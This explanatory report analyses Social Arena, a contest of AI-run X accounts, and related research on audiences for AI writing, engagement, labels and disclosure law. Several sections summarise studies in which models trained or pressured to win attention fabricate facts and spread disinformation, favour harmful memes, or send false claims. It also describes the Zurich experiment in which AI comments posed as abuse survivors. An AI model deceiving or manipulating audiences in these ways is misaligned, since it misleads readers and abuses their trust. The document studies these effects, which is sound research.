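Public rankings of AI models also attract an audience. In *Gaming the Arena*, a study of LMArena (now called Arena), Hind (2025) argues that a "viral" desire for attention, both inside and outside the AI community, drives the spread of contests in which models "battle" each other. Attention helps companies grow and sell their products, and Hind calls developers' attempts to win it through the rankings "arena gaming".

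The argument applies to Social Arena in two ways. The agents compete for attention on X, and a contest between famous models attracts attention to Arcada Labs, which sells evaluations to the companies that make such models. The launch text that Y Combinator published for Design Arena invited readers to suggest someone they would like to see on the leaderboard. This doesn't make the figures false, but it gives the organiser a reason to prefer a contest that is fun to watch over an informative one. For example, ten near-identical accounts per model would be less fun to watch than five rivals with personalities.

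Developers have tried to raise their models' rankings. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that a few large companies could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4, according to the paper's abstract, as quoted by Willison. Reiter (2025) explains that this misleads even if nobody cheats, because some versions will do well by chance. If 27 equally good versions each receive a score with a typical error of 10 points, the top scorer will on average appear about 20 points better than it is. The same could happen on X if a developer ran 27 accounts and advertised the most popular one.

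There is also a good case for public contests, including points made by their critics. Singh and colleagues credit Chatbot Arena with giving many people access to models and letting a large, varied group of users have a say in what matters. They think its organisers could restore trust by sampling models more fairly and setting clear rules for removing them. The founders of Design Arena argued in their launch text that developers feel no pressure to improve their models' taste without a benchmark for it. Contests also publicise poor results, such as a model winning fewer than 76 followers, which a company testing its own model in private would have had little reason to announce.

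Because the agents posted in public, anyone who found the accounts could test whether their likes have much to do with taste by comparing posts from the same account. Comparing the five accounts with each other wouldn't be enough, since two unrelated rankings of five agree completely once in 120 cases and partly much more often. An evaluator could pair a post that got many likes per view with one on the same subject that got few, hide the figures, and ask experienced editors which is better written. If the editors chose the more popular post about half the time over several hundred pairs, likes would have almost no relation to taste as editors understand it. A rate of 70% would give Arcada Labs its first real evidence that an audience on X can recognise good writing by an AI model.

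## How accounts run by AI fare with human readers

Unlike Design Arena's voters, who don't know which model made the work they judge, people on X can see an account's profile when they decide whether to follow it. Some may not want to follow an AI however well it writes. X requires automated accounts to carry a label, though it is unclear whether Social Arena's accounts had one. If readers could tell that AI models wrote the posts, this reluctance might help explain why no account had more than 76 followers in February.

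The effect of an AI's writing is separate from the effect of knowing that an AI wrote it. Let *H* be the share of a profile's visitors who follow the account after reading posts by a person. Let *A* be the share who follow after reading an AI's posts without knowing who wrote them, and *L* the share who follow after reading the same posts with an AI label. The difference between an openly AI-run account and a human one is then:

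*L* − *H* = (*A* − *H*) + (*L* − *A*)

Here *A* − *H* is the effect of the text, and *L* − *A* is the effect of knowing that an AI runs the account. With invented values of 5% for *H*, 6% for *A* and 4% for *L*, the AI's writing would raise the figure by one percentage point and the label would lower it by two. The effect of knowing also includes curiosity, which leads some people to follow an AI account. Curiosity counteracts any reluctance, and it probably fades as AI accounts become common.

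### When readers don't know

People seem to respond to unlabelled AI writing about as well as to human writing. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six posts from before 2020, which two models rewrote using four prompts. Each of 214 participants saw one original and three rewritten posts, all unlabelled, and rated how trustworthy and transparent they seemed. Rewriting had no detectable effect on either rating. Participants then judged which posts involved AI. They were right 49% of the time and, when unsure, tended to assume a person had written the post.

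The wording of the prompt did affect ratings. Participants rated posts higher when the prompt told the model to add an idea missing from the original, even though the model had made the idea up. But the models in this experiment only polished a person's draft, while a Social Arena agent also chooses the subject and writes from scratch. Readers who find a post trustworthy may still not follow its author.

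Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) studied engagement on LinkedIn in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*. They collected 995,629 posts from June 2025 to February 2026 and used a detector to score each from 0 to 1 for AI involvement. Their main analysis compared posts by the same author, which removes lasting differences in fame or profession, and covered 559,149 posts by 106,968 people. A score 0.1 higher was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments, which would be about 16% over the full range from 0 to 1.

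Most of this advantage came from the form of the posts. Posts with higher scores were longer and less likely to contain a link, and both traits were associated with more engagement on LinkedIn. Length accounted for 59.9% of the association and links for 34.0%. After Wu and colleagues adjusted for ten such features, almost none of the association remained. Posts on X are usually much shorter than the study's 50-word minimum, so an agent there has less room to gain from length.

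The study is correlational, and people may use AI mainly for the posts they care about most. The detector also wrongly put 6.6% of posts from before ChatGPT's release in its highest AI class, compared with 23.2% of recent posts that it put there, so up to about 28% of the recent posts in that class could be misclassified.

The study's comparison between authors is a closer match for an account written entirely by AI, and its results were less favourable. After adjusting for follower counts, which were missing for most posts, authors whose average score was 0.1 higher received about 3.5% fewer reactions but 13% more comments. These authors also differed in country and subject, so AI may not be the cause. Every author was presumably a person with a career and colleagues, and readers may have been responding to that person as much as to the text.

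### What a label changes

AI labels usually reduce engagement, but estimates of how much vary widely. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) studied TikTok after it introduced a disclosure policy for AI content and ran eight preregistered experiments. The newsletter Science Says reports in *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement* that the TikTok data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, and that posts readers knew to be AI-made received 7 to 8% fewer likes.

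The experiments also tested what caused the loss. Carney and colleagues found that people felt less connected to the creator, partly because they thought the creator had made less effort. The loss disappeared when the AI tool seemed to demand effort from its user. Doubts about quality and a general dislike of AI did not explain the loss.

Much larger losses appeared in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, for which Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer ran two online experiments with 325 and 371 people. Participants viewed Instagram profiles whose visual content carried different labels. The content itself was identical, so any difference in response came from the label. Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, gives the approximate drop in emotional engagement, compared with content labelled as human-made:

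| Label | Emotional content | Informative content |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced with AI | 24 percentage points | 13 percentage points |
| Generated by AI | 46 percentage points | 27 percentage points |

Social Arena's posts are fully AI-generated, and subjects such as sports results or space travel are probably closer to informative content than to a travel influencer's sunset picture, so 27 points would be the most relevant figure. But the participants saw pictures in a survey that drew attention to the label, and they reported their feelings instead of scrolling past or tapping a button. The TikTok figure is probably a better guide to ordinary behaviour, although labelled and unlabelled TikTok posts may also differ in content.

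In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 participants saw AI-generated images with basic, moderate or very detailed labels, and more detail did not reduce engagement. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports on research into online adverts that combined eight studies and found that disclosing AI use lowered the click-through rate by 2.23 percentage points. The drop was larger for handmade products, presumably because buyers care more about who made them.

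Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes research on short videos in which disclosing the use of AI could raise engagement even as it lowered viewers' opinion of the quality. Curiosity is one possible reason. If so, an AI account could attract readers who don't think much of its posts.

None of these figures measures how a label affects the decision to follow an account, but a calculation shows how strong that effect would have to be to explain Social Arena's results. If a label reduces the number of followers by a share *d*, an account with 76 followers would have had 76 ÷ (1 − *d*) without it.

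| Assumed loss from the label | Followers without the label |
|---|---|
| 8% | 83 |
| 27% | 104 |
| 46% | 141 |
| 90% | 760 |

Even without a 46% loss from a label, the leading account would have a tiny following. The effect could be larger, because X shows posts to more people when it expects them to react. If a label cut both the number of views and the share of viewers who follow by 46%, the account would have had about 260 followers without it. For the account to have had 1,000 followers without the label, the label would have to have reduced its following by more than 92%.

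A label may also affect following more than liking. A reader can enjoy one joke without caring who wrote it, but following means expecting more from the same author, and Carney and colleagues found that a label weakens that sense of connection. However, Science Says cautions that the loss might not occur on accounts where readers expect AI. Someone who knowingly visits an AI's profile would not be disappointed to learn that no human wrote the posts.

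The novelty of AI-run accounts probably helped them less in early 2026 than it had two years before. Willison (2026) complained on February 23 about AI bots that answer people's posts on Twitter with generic comments, often with a question added to prolong the exchange. A Social Arena agent that replied to strangers would have looked like another of these bots, and readers may have judged even its good replies more harshly because of the bad ones they had seen from others.

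### Truth Terminal and the money around it

Many readers are willing to follow AI accounts. Truth Terminal, an AI that the researcher Andy Ayrey put on X in June 2024, had about a quarter of a million followers by March 2025, according to Solana's *Slop World*. They included the former chief executive of GitHub and a well-known podcast host. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* describes the system as an open Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which Ayrey trained further on conversations with a modified Claude Opus. Its posts about how ideas spread were crude and absurd, unlike what an ordinary chatbot would write.

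Truth Terminal had help that Social Arena's agents apparently lacked. In October 2024, an anonymous contributor to X's fact-checking notes said that the bot wrote its own content but its creator, Ayrey, curated and posted it (Birdwatch Archive, 2024). The Collective Intelligence Project also says the bot has only "limited autonomy" to post. Ayrey says the investor Marc Andreessen privately checked that the system was autonomous before giving it $50,000 in Bitcoin, but Andreessen did not respond when the BBC asked him for comment (*An AI became a crypto millionaire*, 2025).

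Choosing which drafts to publish can greatly improve an account, even if no draft is edited. If an editor always picked the best of ten drafts, the average published post would be better than about 91% of what the model wrote. The number of drafts Ayrey rejected is unknown. An agent in Social Arena could in principle write ten drafts and choose one itself, but the choice would depend on the model's judgment instead of a person's.

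Money also brought Truth Terminal attention. On October 10, 2024, an anonymous account replied to one of its posts with a link to $GOAT, a new cryptocurrency based on its jokes. Hu and Rong (2025) write in *Spore in the Wild* that Truth Terminal issued the coin itself, but Ayrey told the BBC that neither he nor the AI had created it. According to the Daily Dot, holders of the coin began posting to Truth Terminal, and the price jumped when it posted about the coin. Many of them sent it tokens, and its wallet was soon worth almost $500,000. People who owned $GOAT had a financial reason to follow the account and make it famous, whatever they thought of its writing.

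The number of followers just before the coin appeared would be the most useful figure, but it is unclear. The account had nearly 250,000 followers in October 2025, so it seems to have gained few in the seven months after March. This is consistent with most of them having come for the craze, but the account may also have already reached most of the people who would like it.

Hu and Rong's own case, Spore.fun, had stronger guarantees of autonomy but was just as closely tied to speculation. Its agents ran inside a sealed part of the processor that is meant to stop even the machine's owner from interfering. Each agent launched a coin and promoted it on X. The agent could produce "offspring" if its coin reached a value of $500,000, but had to delete itself if the coin didn't reach that value in time.

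Between January and April 2025, Hu and Rong collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, of which 16,268 (94.5%) were replies. They take this as a sign of high engagement with other accounts, but it doesn't show how much interest anyone took in what the agent wrote. The agent's offspring quickly attracted market attention, and one developer recalled that speculators invested heavily in the first two almost at once. By May 2025, after 13 descendants over four generations, only the original agent was still running, which suggests that money and publicity didn't guarantee an agent a lasting audience.

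### Agents that had to find people themselves

AI Village offers a comparison with Social Arena. Its agents each have a virtual computer and, in November 2025, worked four hours every weekday. On November 17, the organisers told them to start Substack newsletters and "join the blogosphere". AI Digest reports that most immediately had trouble with logins and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. Seven had published a first post by the evening.

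Ten agents eventually had newsletters, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the models in Social Arena. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the agents did less well at interacting with other bloggers. It is unclear how many subscribers any of them gained, so the trial shows that agents could publish but gives little evidence of whether people wanted to read their newsletters.

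Two other AI Village projects have figures for human participation. According to an AI Digest summary written by a Claude model, the agents planned an experiment on human trust in September 2025 that needed 126 responses, but they got 39. After two weeks, they discovered they had never built the different conditions they meant to compare. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026), one of the agents, announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that their appeal for Doctors Without Borders had raised $115 from three supporters.

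Donating money or filling in a survey takes more commitment than following an account, so these totals can't be compared directly with Social Arena's. They do suggest that agents struggled to reach people even with a good cause and some public interest in the project. Part of the difficulty was technical. Social Arena's harness removed one such obstacle by handling posting for its agents, but this didn't bring them any readers.

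### Networks where the readers are AI too

AI accounts look far more popular on networks made for them. Chirper.ai resembles X, but all its accounts are AI agents. A person writes a short description of each agent, which then posts, comments and follows others on its own. *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) covers 65,856 of these agents, with about 1.5 million posts and 6.3 million comments. That is more than four comments per post, which is more than most new accounts on X get.

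Zhu and colleagues compared the agents with users of Mastodon, a network of people and some conventional bots, using 16.1 million posts from 2024. (The paper gives both 117,000 and 177,355 as the number of Mastodon users.) The agents used about twice as many different emoji per post as people did and disclosed personal details in 42% of their posts, compared with 23% for people. The agents mentioned another account in 31.3% of their posts and comments, compared with 3.3% on Mastodon.

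Many of the accounts the agents mentioned did not exist. Zhu and colleagues looked up 232,858 mentions of accounts missing from their data and found no such account in 99.8% of cases. A person who never got an answer would probably stop writing, but an agent will carry on if its harness starts another cycle, so its activity is weak evidence that anyone is responding.

The unequal popularity seen on human social networks can also appear without human readers. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) covers a year of Chirper.ai and reports a scale-free pattern, in which a few accounts have a very large number of connections and most have few. A popular account on such a network may owe its position to early luck or to how the software suggests accounts.

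The total number of followers is even less informative. On a closed network, each follow by one agent gives another agent a follower, so the average number of followers equals the average number of accounts followed. If the harness made 1,000 agents follow ten accounts each, they would average ten followers even if every post were gibberish. Human attention is scarce because people have other things to do, whereas an agent's attention takes some computing and its operator decides how much to supply.

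On AI-Gram, a picture-sharing network for AI agents, people can like posts but can't comment or follow. In each cycle, an agent sees a selection of posts and chooses whether to post, comment, reply with a picture, like, follow or wait. It then pauses for 10 to 45 minutes before the next cycle. In *AI-Gram*, Shin (2026) counted 1,007 agents, 6,255 posts and 8,286 comments, and reported one chain of picture replies that was 60 images long.

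Posts that started such chains had an average engagement of 13.0, compared with 1.7 for other posts. But Shin counts the replies in the chain as engagement, so part of the difference comes from the definition. The result may still indicate what GPT-4o, the model behind the agents, tends to answer. To learn what people like, a researcher would have to count human likes separately. Moltbook was also very busy, yet researchers called it "socially hollow", according to The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*.

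AI-generated music also draws a small audience relative to its volume. Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that fully AI-generated tracks make up more than half of uploads on peak days but only 1–3% of streams. The comparison is loose, because Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations and new uploads compete with decades of older music.

### Reluctance or obscurity

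The evidence suggests that Social Arena's accounts have small followings mainly because few people come across them, rather than because readers are reluctant to follow AI. Readers seldom recognise unlabelled AI writing, and the measured effects of labels are too small to reduce a large following to 76 people. New human accounts also struggle to get noticed. Truth Terminal overcame this problem with the help of a wealthy patron, a cryptocurrency and probably a human editor, but many lesser-known AI accounts were promoted and still failed.

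Dull posts and a strong effect of AI labels on following would both produce many views and few followers, so the available evidence can't show which is responsible. It also doesn't show how many people followed out of curiosity about the contest. Arcada Labs could test this by showing people a profile with ten of an agent's posts and asking whether they would follow it. One group would see no mention of AI, a second would see an AI label, and a third would see the label and learn that the account was competing against other models. With about 900 people in each group, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the follow rate from 20% to 15%. People don't always do what they say they would, so the differences between groups would be more reliable than the rates themselves.

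## What competing for attention does to what models write

An agent that gains few followers can respond by writing differently. According to The Decoder, Arcada Labs doesn't tell its agents to chase viral posts, but the agents see new engagement figures after every hourly cycle. If an agent's calm post about a storm got 60 views and its angry post about a politician got 600, the agent would have a reason to write more angry posts.

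People face a similar incentive. *Reddit analysis provides new insight into why online groups become more negative* (Petrova, 2026) describes research by Hongkai Mao and Joshua Conrad Jackson on why long discussions turn negative. The researchers suggest that people want to say something unique, and that negative comments stand out more easily. An agent looking for posts that stand out could also become more negative.

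### Feedback, selection and training

An audience can influence what models write through feedback to a running agent, selection between models, or training.

| Pressure | What it changes | Does it apply in Social Arena? |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback within a run | The agent's context, and so what its own account posts next | Yes, every hour |
| Selection by a public ranking | Which models people use, and which versions makers release | Possibly, but there is no known case |
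| Training on engagement | The model's weights, and so its behaviour for everyone who uses it | There is no known case |

Selection can affect what models write even if no model learns anything. If a developer ran ten versions of a model on X and released the one with the most likes, it would also be choosing whatever had earned those likes, including any exaggeration. *The Leaderboard Illusion* documented companies choosing between versions in this way for Chatbot Arena. They have much less reason to do so for Social Arena, where the most popular account has 76 followers.

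The difference between feedback and training matters because the best-known evidence that audiences make models less honest comes from training.

### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 training items and 1,024 test items.

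For the social media task, the model read an article and wrote two competing posts. Its instructions were to write a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts". GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 readers with different personalities, who each commented on both posts and liked one.

El and Zou used these choices in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to reproduce the post that most readers preferred, along with the reasoning behind it, and discarded the other post. In a method they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each reader had thought. Training with text feedback minimises this quantity:

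Loss = −log *P*(preferred post | article) − Σ log *P*(thoughts of reader *i* | article, both posts)

The sum covers all 20 readers. Without it, the formula describes rejection fine-tuning.

| Model | Wins against its version before training | Posts with numbers not in the article | Posts encouraging unsafe acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | | 1.66% | 1.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 3.97% | 1.69% |
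| Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 4.79% | 1.86% |
| Llama before training | | 7.78% | 0.98% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 6.64% | 1.24% |
| Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 5.53% | 1.37% |

The paper reports that for Qwen trained with text feedback, a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The 7.5% is the amount by which the model's win rate exceeded 50%, not an increase in likes. The increase in disinformation amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. With the same training, Llama's disinformation rate fell by 28.9%.

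"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o checked whether each post contained numbers that weren't in the article. One article said a bombing in Quetta had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model wrote 80. The check would have missed a false claim without a number and flagged a correct number from another source.

In sales and elections, misleading or populist content increased for both models with both training methods. However, the abstract pairs figures from different training runs. It lists a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain is from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which raised deception by only 5.7%. For elections, it lists Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with increases in disinformation and populism from a Qwen run that gained only 2.4%. These pairs therefore don't show how much misleading or populist content accompanies a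 given gain in sales or votes.

El and Zou repeated the experiments with a second simulated audience, whose members had an age, sex, education, income and type of home area but no life story. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections again rose in every case. In the social media task, unsupported numbers became more common for Qwen with text feedback and less common in the other three cases. Across both audiences, they became more common in three of eight cases and less common in five, although the trained models won more likes in all eight. The social media task is the most similar to Social Arena, but its evidence on disinformation is the weakest in the paper.

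Human judges evaluated only the sales pitches. They preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to its 55.9% win rate with simulated customers. So what a model learns from a simulated audience can appeal to people too. But El and Zou point out that real users may recognise fabricated information and penalise it, which would make lying less rewarding.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a larger effect in a setting where invented claims are easier to identify. Small Qwen models played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, and each trial had a fixed list of evidence. Their reward depended on how far they moved a juror, played by another model, towards conviction. When the juror began with a 10% belief in conviction, 100 training steps raised fabricated claims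 from about one per trial to more than six.

Fabrication and logical argument were both among the strategies most closely associated with success, and the reward didn't distinguish between them. The models also became worse at recognising their own fabrications, so not all of these were deliberate lies. Wei and colleagues got the best balance of persuasion and honesty by combining instructions on acceptable strategies, a few honest examples, and penalties for misleading ones. A developer who trained a model on likes could presumably reduce the damage similarly, but would first need a reliable way to detect false posts.

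### Agents that nobody retrains

The models in Social Arena don't change during the contest, so these results don't apply to them directly. An agent might still pick up the same habits through its context.

On Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, there was no sign of this. The researchers behind *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups, for example of ten, and identified the 30% with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest in each group. They then compared the meaning of these posts with that of the next group:

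Adaptation = change in distance from unpopular posts − change in distance from popular posts

A positive result means the agent moved towards what other agents had upvoted. The results centred on zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores. But Moltbook's agents may have paid little attention to their scores, whereas a Social Arena agent reviews its figures every hour.

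Stakes seem to matter more than feedback. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), ten models played investors in a simulated meme market. In each round, a model read about a viral event, chose a meme and a community to post it in, and earned simulated upvotes. Every model chose harmful memes more often when it had to meet a target to stay in the market. The average increase was 14.8 percentage points, and GPT-5.1 went from 39% to 61%.

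The change appeared in the first round, and no model's rate rose significantly afterwards. Sakib and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the rule that agents could be eliminated. There is no evidence that Social Arena has such a rule, but its full prompt is unpublished, and one sentence in it about closing unpopular accounts could affect what the models write more than a month of view counts.

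Even without the threat, the models chose harmful memes between 26% and 79% of the time, although the prompt included a warning that such memes might be removed. The models seem to have predicted that offensive content would be popular, which was usually correct in the simulation because Sakib and colleagues gave harmful memes the highest base score in 70% of cases.

Competition can also produce false statements when nobody sets out to provoke them. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), AI agents ran competing businesses and emailed one another. Of their 2,583 emails, 12.6% were misaligned, mostly because they contained false factual claims that persisted even though they could be checked. Agents were more likely to send such emails when they were short of stock or had just received one, but less likely as the businesses went on.

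So agents may mislead others without any retraining, but there is little evidence that they get steadily worse as they compete. None of these three studies measured how human readers responded. Arcada Labs could test the effect of reader feedback by running several accounts per model on X. Half would see the true engagement figures for their posts, and the other half would see figures shuffled among their posts. If the accounts with true figures made more false claims after a month, reader feedback would be the likely cause.

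### Exposure to toxic posts

Agents on X also read what others write, so hostile posts might affect them even if hostility earns no likes. Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026), in *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, examined this on Chirper.ai, a social network where every account is an AI agent. They collected 10.4 million posts and comments by about 75,000 agents and kept the roughly 8 million in English. An automated classifier scored each text, and they counted the highest-scoring 10% as toxic.

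Chirper.ai doesn't disclose which posts an agent sees, so the study counts an agent as exposed to a post only if the agent commented on it. Agents were more likely to have written a toxic comment after answering toxic posts than after answering the same number of other posts. Very toxic posts had no clearly greater effect than moderately toxic ones. The number of toxic posts an agent had answered alone predicted whether it had ever written a toxic comment with about 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for always guessing "yes".

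Much of this could reflect how active an agent was. If every comment had a 5% chance of being toxic regardless of what the agent had read, about 40% of agents would have written at least one toxic comment after 10 comments, and about 92% after 50. The study's correlations fit this explanation, since the number of toxic comments an agent wrote correlated about as strongly with the number of non-toxic posts it answered (0.745) as with the number of toxic posts it answered (0.749).

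Activity can't explain why toxic posts had a stronger effect than an equal number of other posts, but an agent's persona might, since a quarrelsome agent may seek out quarrels. Coppolillo and colleagues used a language model to check the agents' descriptions and found that about 68% of the agents that wrote toxic comments had no explicit instruction to do so. This weakens the persona explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a description can make an agent quarrelsome without asking for toxicity. The models were also old: GPT-3.5 and a 34-billion-parameter open model produced more than 80% of the content.

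*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) provides more direct evidence that toxic text in a model's context can affect its output. Agents imitating social media users seldom wrote toxic replies without examples to follow. They did so more often when the prompt included the user's past comments, and the larger models were often more toxic than the examples. A Social Arena agent that reads its own angry posts when it reviews its figures could reinforce that tone in the same way.

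It is less clear whether toxic posts would get more engagement. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) reports that, of the Chirper.ai agents that had posted something toxic, 80% got slightly more engagement on their other posts, while the remaining 20% got far more on their toxic ones. But the audience on Chirper.ai was other agents, and the 2024 audit of X found that its For You feed amplified toxic posts.

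### Consent and the Zurich experiment

Social Arena's readers became part of a test without agreeing to it. They could scroll past a post or block the account only after the post had reached them, and only readers who knew about the contest could decide whether to take part.

In a much harder case, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-generated comments on Reddit's r/changemyview, a forum where people post opinions for others to challenge, to test whether AI could change people's minds. They used dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that the accounts posted more than 1,700 comments and posed as people such as a sexual assault survivor and a domestic violence counsellor.

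The researchers informed the moderators afterwards, as a "disclosure step" in the study. The moderators then told the forum's 3.8 million users, and Reddit called the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment", according to Ho (2025). Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the moderators called it "psychological manipulation".

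The moderators did not object to research in general. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* quotes them as saying they had helped more than a dozen research teams. They also considered an earlier OpenAI experiment acceptable because it used an offline archive of the forum, so no user unknowingly argued with an AI.

The researchers said they had reviewed the comments before posting "to ensure no harmful or unethical content was published". Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval but said the principal investigator had received a warning. The review is a weak defence, because the invented identities passed it. Someone who described their own assault in reply to a supposed survivor would have wrongly believed they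 were confiding in a real one, a much larger deception than hiding which software wrote the comment.

The best argument for secrecy is that people may respond differently when they know they are talking to an AI or taking part in a test. But researchers can hide a study's purpose without deceiving strangers about who is speaking. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots, one of which quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Using a chatbot to argue with study participants is far less intrusive than inventing a survivor to take part in a public debate.

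Social Arena is easier to defend than the Zurich study. Arcada Labs announced it and showed the results on a website, and there is no sign that the company was trying to change anyone's opinions or that the agents invented human life stories. But the Zurich study was more careful in one respect, because people read its comments before posting them. Announcing the contest on a website also doesn't inform X users who have never heard of it and get a reply from one of its agents. They would need a clear label on the account.

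### Disclosure laws in the EU and California

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. People must learn this by the first interaction, so a notice on a separate website would not be enough. Anyone who uses AI to publish text that informs the public on matters of public interest must also disclose the use of AI, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

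Under the Act's original timetable, these duties began on August 2, 2026, more than six months after Social Arena started, so they did not apply to the posts behind the February figures. If Arcada Labs ran the contest again today and its agents replied to people in the EU, the duty to inform them would probably apply, even though the company is in San Francisco. The rule on public-interest text might cover a post about an election but probably not a joke about football. The exemption for human-reviewed text would not apply to the election post, because no human reviews the contest's posts.

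California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale, or to influence their vote. A bot that clearly discloses that it's a bot doesn't break this law. Social Arena's agents had nothing to sell and no known political aim, so the law as enacted probably doesn't apply to them, even without a label. State legislators have since considered broader disclosure rules, which could change that. The state's AI Transparency Act concerns images, video and audio, so it wouldn't cover text posts.

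### The case for public trials

Artificial tests can be badly misleading about how AI affects people. In Kalla's experiment, eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no policy question, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into such conversations. A simulated audience could be just as misleading about what agents on X do to attract readers.

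It is also better to discover bad behaviour while an account is small. If an agent with 76 followers starts inventing quotations, few people are likely to believe them, and anyone can examine its posts. Invented quotations from an agent with a million followers would do far more damage. Spammers already run AI accounts on X, but they have no reason to publish what they learn.

The downsides fall on the people who see the posts, while the organiser gets the data and the publicity. One contest with five accounts adds very little to what is on X, but a thousand companies could justify their own contests the same way, and together those would add much more.

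The public benefit also depends on what the organiser publishes. There is no analysis on record of whether the agents' posts became angrier or less accurate. For a future contest, Arcada Labs could label every account, forbid invented personal experiences and have someone ready to stop an agent that harasses people. It could also publish every post, including any that it or the agents deleted, with the figures the agent saw before writing each one.
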